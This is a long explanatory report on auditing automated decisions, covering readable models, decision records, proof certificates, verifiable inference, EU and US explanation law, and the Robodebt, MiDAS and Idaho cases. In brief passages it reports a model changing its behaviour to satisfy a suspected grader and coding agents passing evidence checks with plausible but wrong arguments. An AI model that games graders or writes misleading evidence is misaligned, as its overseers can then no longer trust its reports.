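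### Whether readable models help people catch mistakes

One of Rudin's arguments for interpretable models is that people can find and correct the models' errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people.

The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see its formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features of each apartment or all eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and both versions of the model made the same predictions for all but one unusual apartment, so nearly any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

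People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

Readable formulas also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. People who could see a formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't.

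A second experiment with lower prices gave the same results. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with a readable formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out which apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with information, so they overlooked what was unusual about the apartments.

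The participants were members of the public working online, and trained loan officers might do better. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that a points table will make its staff good at spotting errors. It could have officers judge each application before they see the score, and flag any with unusual features.

In the experiments, the simple formula did help people work out what the model would do in other cases. Ana needs to do that to dispute a refusal, and an auditor needs to do it to find an unfair rule. The experiments didn't test either of those tasks, so they don't undermine Rudin's whole argument.

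### Derivations that are too long to read

A derivation can be faithful and still be useless to its reader. Ana's derivation took three lines, but under a policy with over a thousand rules it might take hundreds. Certificates from verification tools, which contain the evidence for a verdict in machine-checkable form, have the same problem.

*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026), by Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo of J.P. Morgan, presents a system that describes such certificates in English. Their certificates concern financial compliance procedures. One might list the steps by which a payment could reach settlement without passing a sanctions check.

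They treat an explanation as faithful if a reader could rebuild the certificate from it. One small network writes the explanation, a second rebuilds the certificate from that text alone, and an ordinary program compares the result with the original. An explanation passes if the rebuilt certificate contains no wrong facts. This resembles the round-trip check on translated policies, but here the original is already formal, so the comparison can be exact.

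The system passed on 378 of 420 certificates (90.0%). The best of 16 pairings of large language models, with Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles, passed on 76.1%. The comparison favours the small networks because their system could choose among up to 37 attempts, while the language models had only one. With a single configuration, the small networks passed on 61.7%. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that 37 language-model calls would take about six minutes and cost $0.74 per certificate. They consider this impractical at scale, but it seems acceptable for a refused loan.

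An explanation can also pass the test but leave out something important. Rodriguez and colleagues note that listing every state in a ten-step path may make an explanation less clear, while omitting states from some other kinds of proof could undermine them. The people who run the compliance procedures found the explanations understandable, but the researchers haven't yet done a formal study with readers.

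A short explanation with the rest of the derivation available on request, as in MYCIN, is probably the best compromise.

### What looking inside the network adds

Researchers can also study a network's internal activity, which sometimes reveals what its text leaves out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes tests of this kind in which the model sometimes changed its behaviour to satisfy a suspected grader. Young cites other work that looked inside models for information about whether an answer was correct, even when the written reasoning didn't include it.

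This helps developers look for problems, but a bank couldn't yet use it to justify refusing Ana. If researchers found internal activity that corresponded to "missed payment" while the model processed her file, they would know that the model had registered the missed payment, but not that this led to the refusal. Suppressing the activity and running the model again would give better evidence, but would still test only one factor in a very large computation. Even a complete account of that computation would explain only what caused the refusal, and the bank would still have to show that this was an acceptable reason to refuse a loan.

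## Records and certificates that let an outsider check a decision

Even a faithful explanation usually comes from the organization that made the decision, so someone who doesn't trust that organization needs records to check the decision against. For some steps, a mathematical certificate can let them verify the result without trusting the organization at all.

### Auditing one refused benefit

Suppose a city pays a housing benefit to tenants whose income over the past three months averaged less than $2,000 a month. On 1 April it raises the limit to $2,100, but claims that arrive before then stay under the old limit. A learned model reads the payslips, caseworkers can correct its figures, and a rule base decides. The city refuses Omar's claim, and he complains. An auditor asks for the record:

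```
claim 5521   received 30 March, decided 9 April 10:05
documents    payslips for January, February and March
model        reader 4.1, run 9 April 10:01
             income read: 1,900 / 1,900 / 1,900
changed      10:03, caseworker 17: March 1,900 -> 2,350
             note: "back pay of 450 left out"
rules        version 7 (limit 2,000)
derivation   average 2,050; not below 2,000; refuse
```

The auditor runs version 7 on the corrected incomes and also gets a refusal, so the program applied its rules properly. But with the model's own figures, the average would have been $1,900 and Omar would have received the benefit, so the refusal resulted from the caseworker's change. The auditor therefore looks up how the city treats back pay and finds that it counts toward the months in which the tenant earned it. Omar's payslip shows that he earned the $450 last autumn, so the refusal was wrong.

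Each part of the record answers a different question:

| If this is missing | The auditor can't find out |
|---|---|
| Payslips | Whether the recorded incomes are true, or when Omar earned the back pay |
| Rule version | Whether the program used the old limit or the new one, under which $2,050 would have qualified |
| Model version | Which other claims to recheck if this model turns out to misread payslips |
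| Derivation | Which condition Omar failed, unless the auditor can rerun the rules |
| Human changes | That the model's figures would have led to approval |
| Times | Which limit should have applied, and whether the caseworker wrote the note before the decision or after the complaint |

The derivation is the easiest part to omit, because the auditor can recompute it from the inputs and the rules. It is still worth keeping, since a mismatch between the stored and recomputed versions suggests a fault or an altered record.

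A record is weak evidence if the city can rewrite it without being detected. The city can guard against this by sending a digest of each record to an outside body on the day it creates the record. A digest, or hash, is a short string computed from a file so that nobody can practically find another file with the same digest. If an employee later changes even one character of the record, its digest will no longer match the one the outside body holds. This doesn't stop the employee from writing something false in the first place.

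### Replaying the decision

The same rules and inputs give the same result on any computer, as long as the record includes everything the program reads, such as the day's date. An auditor often can't replay a hosted language model in this way:

- The model usually picks its words partly at random, so the auditor needs the random seed, the number that determined those choices.
- The provider may have changed or withdrawn the model since the decision.
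- Computers round fractions, so the order of additions affects the result. In the most common format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server handles many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order.

These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change a word choice, and Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that one changed word alters everything the model writes after it. An engineer can reproduce the output exactly with the model's weights and a log of the hardware, software versions, seed and group size, but outside auditors rarely have the weights of a commercial model.

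The city stored what the model read, and anyone can compare that with the payslips, so Omar's auditor doesn't need to rerun the model. Rerunning it matters more when the output is a judgment, such as a score for how likely a claim is to be fraudulent.

### Separating what can be recomputed from what can't

Records are most useful when they separate mechanical steps from judgments. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, did this for preference labels, which developers use in training to mark one of two responses as better. Usually a person or a language model picks the better response directly. In their method, a language model classifies the prompt's topic and answers nine yes-or-no questions about the prompt and the response. Eight written rules turn the stored answers into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts,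 from 0 to 4, determines the label.

Suppose a history student asks why an early gas attack killed so many soldiers. One response explains and the other refuses:

| Did the language model record a request for a specific method? | Verdict on the explanation | Verdict on the refusal | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Helpful compliance (4) | Unjustified refusal (1) | The explanation |
| Yes, by mistake | Harmful compliance (0) | Justified refusal (3) | The refusal |

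An auditor who disagrees with the label can find the stored answer that led to it, correct that answer and recompute the label without rerunning the language model. Lyu and Rahmani also used a solver to prove that rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same answers.

The paper says that none of this makes the answers correct. The language model gave no usable answer for eight of 200 test prompts, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm, where a gap in the records is especially worrying. Training a model on 465 labelled pairs reduced its refusals of harmless prompts from 45.2% to 40.8%, but also reduced its refusals of toxic prompts from 86.1% to 85.0%. The main benefit is that people can inspect the labels.

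*'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) describes a similar practice for software that AI agents write. Some requirements, such as showing a warning prominently, are hard to test automatically. For these, Matsakis has the agent write an evidence file that lists the code and tests it relied on and explains why the requirement is met. The build system, which assembles and tests the program, rejects the work if an evidence file is missing or its list is out of date, but it doesn't check the explanation.

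If someone later edits the warning, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider the requirement. Better agents can also reread old explanations and find mistakes. But an agent can pass the check with an argument that is plausible but wrong, and Matsakis warns that agents are prone to shortcuts. The city could handle caseworkers' notes in the same way, with software that requires each change to cite a payslip and reopens the case if somebody corrects that payslip. A person would still have to judge whether the back pay counts.

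### Verification, traceability and correction

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, found 150 eligible papers on neurosymbolic systems and judged the main designs on verification (proving that the system obeys a stated rule), traceability (reconstructing the chain of reasoning behind a decision) and correction (fixing an error without retraining the whole model). They consider these abilities necessary because standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 mostly check that an organization has procedures for managing risk. Even with excellent procedures, the city could wrongly refuse Omar.

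| Design | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network reads the input, then rules decide | Low | High | High |
| Rules shape the network's training | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A logic program reasons over the network's probabilities | Medium | High | Medium |
| A solver decides, with a network guiding its search | High | High | Low |
| A language model draws on a database of linked facts | Low | High | High |

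These ratings are the survey's judgments, not measurements. The city's system belongs in the first row. It gets a low mark for verification because nobody can prove that the model will read every payslip correctly, but this matters less when auditing one claim, because the auditor can look at the payslip.

The high mark for traceability in the last row seems too generous. Guo and colleagues themselves note that a language model may not use the facts it retrieves. The log would then show what the system looked up, but not what it based its answer on.

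The survey also found large gaps in existing systems. Only a small fraction of the literature includes formal reasoning traces, and benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are right. The field therefore lacks a standard measure of how well a recorded chain of reasoning matches the actual computation ("process fidelity"). Formal verification doesn't yet extend to large language models. Databases of facts go out of date, so a system can give a traceable answer based on a repealed regulation.

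The gap between what regulators expect and what systems provide is especially wide in finance. Guo and colleagues cite reviews of 60 and 150 papers that found almost no causal or counterfactual reasoning, and most systems rely on feature attributions. When several AI agents work together, logs record what each agent did, but there is no reliable way to determine which one caused the outcome.

### Proof certificates

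An outsider can independently check a verification result if it comes with a certificate, meaning evidence that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a program may have to try many divisors to find that 8,051 isn't prime, but once it outputs the factors 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the result by multiplying them.

A claim that something never happens usually needs a longer certificate. Suppose the city says that no household can receive more than $600 a month, because the benefit is at most half the rent and the rules count at most $1,200 of rent. A solver assumes the opposite, a benefit above $600, and looks for a contradiction:

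```
benefit - 0.5*rent <= 0        multiply by 1
rent               <= 1,200    multiply by 0.5
sum: benefit       <= 600      contradicts benefit > 600
```

The certificate is the pair of multipliers, 1 and 0.5. With thousands of conditions, finding the right multipliers can require a large and complicated solver. Checking them takes only multiplication, addition and a comparison, so the auditor can use a short program written by someone with no connection to the city. If a bug in the solver produced an invalid certificate, the checker would reject it.

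This works even when the search is enormous. In August 2026 Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab that helped build the platform for the project, reports that the proof took 11 days, 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no steps unproved. A sceptic can check the proof by running Lean's checker, without trusting Claude or Anthropic.

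Unlike a set of housing rules, the theorem is short enough for a mathematician to see at once that it is the right one.

### Committing to a secret rule

Omar's auditor could read the city's rules, but some operators have reasons to keep theirs secret. If a tax office published the signs it uses to choose returns for audit, people who cheat would avoid them. In 2015 the computer scientist Joshua Kroll introduced a way to hold such an office to a rule that outsiders can't see:

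1. Before it looks at any returns, the office combines its rule with a long random key and publishes a digest of the two. This digest is called a commitment. It doesn't reveal the rule, and the office can't later pretend that it committed to a different one.
2. For each taxpayer, the office publishes a commitment to the data it used and another to its decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision.
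4. Anyone can check the proofs, and can also check that the office used the same rule commitment in every case.
5. In a dispute, a court can order the office to hand over the rule and the key, then recompute the digest.

The random key prevents outsiders from finding the rule by guessing. If the office published a digest of the rule alone, such as "audit if deductions exceed 30% of income", an outsider could compute the digests for 1%, 2% and so on until one matched.

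Decisions that use randomness need an extra safeguard, because a dishonest official could rerun a lottery until a friend wins. To guard against this, the office can commit to its program and the list of entrants, then compute the draw from a random number that an outside body publishes afterward.

None of this shows that the rule is fair. The office could commit to auditing everyone in one immigrant neighbourhood, and every proof would still pass. The office can also prove some further properties, for instance that a decision would have been the same if the taxpayer's sex were different. But a rule that passes this test might still rely on something that correlates with sex. Somebody also has to choose which properties to demand.

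The proofs don't show that the data are true. If a clerk types $90,000 instead of $60,000, the proof covers the wrong figure, and the taxpayer can notice only if the office opens the commitment to that figure for them. Decisions that officials make outside the system leave no commitment.

### The cost of proving what a model did

Proving that a simple rule was followed takes little computation, but a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. A verifier can avoid repeating them by making random checks. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of 5,000 × 5,000 numbers, A and B, gives a table C. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes 125 billion steps. The verifier can instead choose a random list of 5,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes 75 million steps, and if C contains an error, the two results almost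 certainly differ. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks and commit the provider to the model's weights.

Such proofs would let customers confirm which model answered them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that users currently can't tell whether a routing service has substituted another model to save money.

The computation needed to prove a model run has fallen quickly. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large with only 16 tokens of text on an ordinary processor. Two systems from November 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, handle much larger models on a single graphics processor. Most of the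 comparison below comes from Solberg, but the figure for FlashProve's overhead comes from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, with about 32 billion |
| Computation compared with running the model | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
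| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the model's weights | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers by default | One token | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |

Sable took 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents of computing to prove a 4,096-token request. That is cheap enough for a benefit decision, but not for every message to a popular chatbot.

Both systems prove the behaviour of a modified model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. A proof about the modified model doesn't apply to the original's answers, so the provider must serve the modified model to customers.

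A faster option is to check only part of the computation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reveals the values along one path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for a zkLLM proof. However, a single check could miss cheating elsewhere in the network.

In Omar's case, a proof that the model read $1,900 from his payslip would add almost nothing, because the auditor can read the payslip. A proof would be more useful for a fraud score from a hosted model, because the city could use it to establish which model produced the score. The city would still need other evidence that the score was right.

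### Secrecy, privacy and storage

Publishing a rule is usually better than proving things about a hidden one. If Omar can read the housing rules, he can find the clause about back pay himself. With a commitment, he could check only that the city had applied the same unseen rule to everyone. Secrecy is easier to defend for fraud checks, which people could evade if they knew them, than for rules about who is entitled to public money.

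Sometimes both the rules and the data are secret, for example when a government decides whose encrypted data it may read. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a system in which the public can audit the records of such decisions without reading them. The government couldn't back-date a record and would have to account for deletions. People would still have to trust whoever approved the secret rules.

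Omar's payslips are the most sensitive and most useful part of his record. Publishing a commitment to his income made with a random key would protect him, but publishing a digest of the income alone wouldn't, because anyone could compute the digest of every whole-dollar income up to $10,000 and find the match. If the city later deletes the payslips, anyone with the commitment and its key can still confirm that a copy Omar kept is genuine, but nobody can redo the audit from the commitment alone.

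Ordinary records cost little to store. At 10 kilobytes each, 100,000 records without scanned documents fill one gigabyte. Sable proofs for all 100,000 decisions would fill about 14 terabytes and cost $6,400 to compute. Since Sable's modified model is exactly repeatable, the city could store just the prompt, seed and output for each decision, and have proofs made only for disputed cases. Somebody would have to keep the model's weights for as long as disputes are possible.

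The city could reasonably publish its rules and commitments, give each claimant their own full record, and let an independent auditor search all the records in confidence. Omar couldn't tell from his own record whether caseworker 17 had made the same mistake with other tenants, but the auditor could find every claim in which that caseworker added back pay.

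## Accountability: who must give reasons, and what follows

The auditor found that the city had wrongly refused Omar's housing benefit, but the finding alone doesn't get him the money. He also needs somebody with the power to make the city answer for the mistake. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) includes this power in its definition of accountability.

Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body or a journalist. If Omar appeals to a tribunal, the elements look like this:

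| Element | In Omar's case | What software can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The city and the tribunal | Nothing, because a law creates this relationship |
| An obligation | The city must respond to his appeal | Deadlines and reminders |
| Explanation and justification | Why the city refused him, and why that was right | The derivation explains the refusal, but a person has to defend how the city treated his back pay |
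| Conduct | Reading the payslips, changing a figure, refusing the claim | A record of all three |
| Questions | Why did caseworker 17 change the March income? | The result with other figures, but not the caseworker's reasons |
| Judgment | The refusal was wrong | A comparison with the formal rules, but no authority over what they mean |
| Consequences | The city pays what it owes and rechecks similar claims | A list of similar claims, and the payment once somebody orders it |

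Records and explanations help most in the middle of the table. Bovens argues that publishing them isn't enough, because transparency doesn't ensure that any particular forum will examine them. The possibility of consequences is essential, although the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, but they can report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister.

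Bovens also separates accountability from control, which includes giving orders and setting limits in advance. A gateway that blocks refunds above $200 controls an agent, but it doesn't make the shop answer to a customer for a refund it should have paid.

It can also be hard to tell who the actor is. One company supplied the model that read Omar's payslips, a programmer wrote the rules, a caseworker changed a figure, and a manager may have told caseworkers how to treat back pay. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. One answer is to hold the whole organization accountable, so that Omar doesn't have to work out who did what. Holding each official responsible for their own part is fairer when the forum considers punishment, but it requires much better records.

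### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people additional rights when an organization makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. One is the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what this phrase means in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

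The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian phone company refused a contract to a customer, CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had classed her as unable to afford the contract.

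An expert for the Austrian court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave each of her factors, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply other scores from the same calculation, covering a year, so that CK could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling Ana that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more income.

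The words "actually applied" rule out an account that merely sounds plausible. But CK can do little to check whether an explanation is faithful, because the Court didn't give her a right to the formula or to other people's scores. If a company believes that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria couldn't keep a general rule that denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

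This seems a reasonable compromise, since most people couldn't use the formula and a court can appoint an expert who can. But it leaves CK dependent on somebody else having the time to examine it.

A counterfactual can also be useful when the person can't act on it. The expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the data the company might have used. If the company told CK that an older customer would have got the contract, she couldn't change her age, but she would have something specific to contest.

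### What the AI Act adds, and when

The GDPR right applies only to fully automated decisions. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has a separate right to an explanation that also covers some decisions made by people. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right applies when an organization relies on the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits are on the list.

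The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Springlex's *Recital 171 Right to explanation of decision* (2024) reproduces the Act's stated purpose for the right, which is to give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer organization BEUC agrees in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), and wants explanations that let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

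The Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Developers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Organizations that use the systems must do the same, and must tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*.

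Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names credit assessment among the uses for which it postponed the requirements. Combining the amendment with FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives these dates:

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Log events, keep the logs and inform people, for listed uses such as credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
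| The same logging and storage duties, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Bring older high-risk systems intended for public authorities into line | 2 August 2030 |
| Explain individual decisions on request | 2 August 2026 on paper, but possibly 2 December 2027 in effect |

The last row is unclear because the European Union's amendment postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk but not the article on explanations. A bank could therefore argue that no credit model is legally "high-risk" before December 2027, so nobody can use the right to an explanation yet. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed the right itself if they had wanted to. The GDPR still applies to fully automated decisions.

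Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough. If the city kept Omar's record for only that long and he learned a year later that back pay counted differently, the auditor would have nothing to examine. The Act sets only a minimum, and an agency should keep records for at least as long as people can appeal or it can demand money back.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell them how to request those reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

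The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be the actual ones, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

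The commentary also lets a lender identify the main reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. Two banks with the same scoring model could therefore lawfully send Ana different main reasons, one naming her income and the other her debt.

Applicants can sue a lender that breaks these rules, and an individual can win up to $10,000 in punitive damages as well as compensation. Courts can therefore enforce the American duty to give reasons, but an applicant has to suspect that the stated reasons are wrong before suing over them.

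Recent changes have mostly affected what people can do with the reasons. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees Regulation B, withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects. Guidance only interprets the law, so the withdrawal didn't remove the duty to give reasons. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed that lenders no longer be liable under the Act for a neutral-looking practice merely because it harms one group more than others. The proposal left the duty to give reasons in place, so Ana could still learn that "length of residence" had counted against her, but she would lose one legal argument against the lender's use of it.

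The three laws accept different kinds of explanation:

| Law | A formula | A list of factors | A counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No, if it is complex and comes without an intelligible explanation | Probably not alone, since it doesn't show how the company used the data | Possibly, as the Court of Justice suggested |
| AI Act | Probably not, because it must be clear and meaningful | Probably, if the organization also explains the system's role | Probably not alone, because it doesn't describe that role |
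| US credit law | No, because it doesn't identify the principal reasons | Yes, if the factors are specific and are the real principal reasons | Usually not alone, because it may omit a principal reason |

A lender that operates in both places could send a short list of factors with one or two checked counterfactuals.

None of this guarantees that the rule behind the decision is lawful. The AI Act may not apply to some of the simplest programs, because it excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. It can still cover expert systems, and the 2026 amendment includes a category for them. But the Act probably doesn't cover a short hand-written formula like the one involved in Australia's best-known case of harm from automated decisions.

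### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. It compared recipients' annual income in tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, it divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year and calculated a debt from the average.

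Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150. (The real rules were more complicated.) A worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. The worker then loses the job, earns nothing, and correctly receives the full benefit for 13 fortnights.

| In each fortnight on the benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
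|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ($1,000 − $150) × 0.5 = $425 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $75 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $425 |

The calculation produces a debt of 13 × $425 = $5,525, although the worker owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

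The rule was short and explicit, and a program could apply it without error. A formal proof that the software implemented it correctly would not have made the rule lawful, because the law required the government to use people's income in each fortnight. The government also left recipients to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

Welfare lawyers and journalists had worked out the method by early 2017, so secrecy wasn't the main obstacle. That year, members of a government appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it kept averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't easily rely on them. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the proposal was inconsistent with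 the law.

This gave a few people something close to accountability and everyone else almost none. The tribunal asked questions and passed judgment, but the consequences were limited to the appellant's case.

The scheme ended after the government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, which it agreed to refund. A class action added A$112 million, including legal costs. After the royal commission's 2023 report revealed more evidence, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times, but the government couldn't discipline those who had already left.

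### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. Among other things, MiDAS compared what workers and their employers had reported. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the worker a questionnaire. If the worker didn't answer in time, it could determine without human review that the worker had committed fraud.

Fraud requires intent, which an unanswered questionnaire doesn't establish. Many workers never saw the questions because the agency had sent them to online accounts the workers had stopped using when their benefits ended. According to the workers' lawsuits, MiDAS also spread a quarter's earnings evenly across its weeks. A person who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 in every week of the claim.

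The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 might owe $5,000 plus interest. The state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

The agency and its contractors could read the rules, but workers received notices with little information about the facts behind the accusation. After lawsuits and pressure from federal officials, the agency reviewed 22,427 determinations that the system had made on its own and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (93%). A later review overturned about 44% of the determinations that had involved staff, so human involvement hadn't been enough to make the process reliable.

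The agency stopped the fully automated determinations in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. A refund doesn't compensate somebody who lost a home or went bankrupt in the meantime, and the state argued that people couldn't sue it for such losses. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed in 2022, nearly nine years after MiDAS began, and the state then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### K.W. v. Armstrong

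Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In 2011 some of these adults learned that the state was cutting their budgets, in some cases by 20% or 30%. When they asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued for them in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court made the state disclose the formula. It was a spreadsheet that turned assessment answers into a dollar amount, much like the points table that decided Ana's loan. A lawyer could have followed the arithmetic for any one person.

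The serious problem was that the state had derived the numbers from past spending data after throwing out most of the records because they were incomplete or made no sense. Reading the finished formula wouldn't have revealed this, so experts needed the data and an account of how the state had built the formula.

In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was arbitrary and violated the participants' right to due process, which requires the state to treat people fairly before taking away something they are entitled to. Court orders had already protected participants from cuts during the case. A 2017 settlement covering about 4,000 people required the state to develop a new system.

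The Idaho participants were better off than most people in Australia and Michigan because a court stopped many of the cuts before it reached a final decision. But all three groups needed lawyers, and judges generally provided the remedy once a bad rule was known.

Explicit rules made the remedies easier to carry out. The Australian government could identify the debts that depended on averaging, and Michigan could list the determinations that no person had reviewed. If caseworkers had made similar mistakes individually and for different reasons, somebody would have had to reopen every case to find them. Explicit rules therefore help correct errors in bulk, provided that somebody can force the correction.

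### Checking the stated reasons against the law

A benefits agency could try to catch bad reasons before they reach a court. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026; first appeared December 2025) presents a system built for this. It checks the notices that California counties send about CalFresh, the state's food assistance programme. It doesn't need access to the software behind a decision, so the decision could have come from a learned model, a rule base or a caseworker.

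OpenAI's o1 language model translates the CalFresh regulations into formulas and keeps the legal citation with each one. It then translates the county's stated reason in the same way, using the same list of terms. An SMT solver checks whether the law, the reason, the facts and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it returns a set of conflicting rules with their citations.

One of their cases is a man in San Diego County who lost his benefits because his income was too high. He earned $12 an hour for 14 hours a week, which the county converted to $728.11 a month, and received $900 every two weeks in unemployment benefits, or $1,950.30 a month. The total was $2,678.41. The formula for the law was:

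```
income > limit(household size)  =>  not eligible
```

With a limit of $2,082, the solver returned `sat`, so the reason was consistent with the refusal. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver returned `unsat` and cited the income rule.

They did the same with 50 cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They took the reasons and facts from published appeal decisions. The solver should accept each original case and reject the version with the reversed outcome:

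| Subject | Original cases accepted | Reversed cases rejected | F1 score for finding the relevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student status | 90% | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 100% | 0.51 |
| Residency | 100% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Resources | 100% | 100% | 0.72 |

The category results average 98%, and the paper gives the overall accuracy as 97.7%. These scores are high, but the test was easy. A careful reader could see without a solver that a notice reading "Your income is too high, so we have approved your benefits" contradicts itself. Real notices are more likely to cite an old limit, use the wrong income or leave out an exception, and the test didn't include deliberate errors of those kinds. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that their controlled cases don't represent the full complexity of real decisions.

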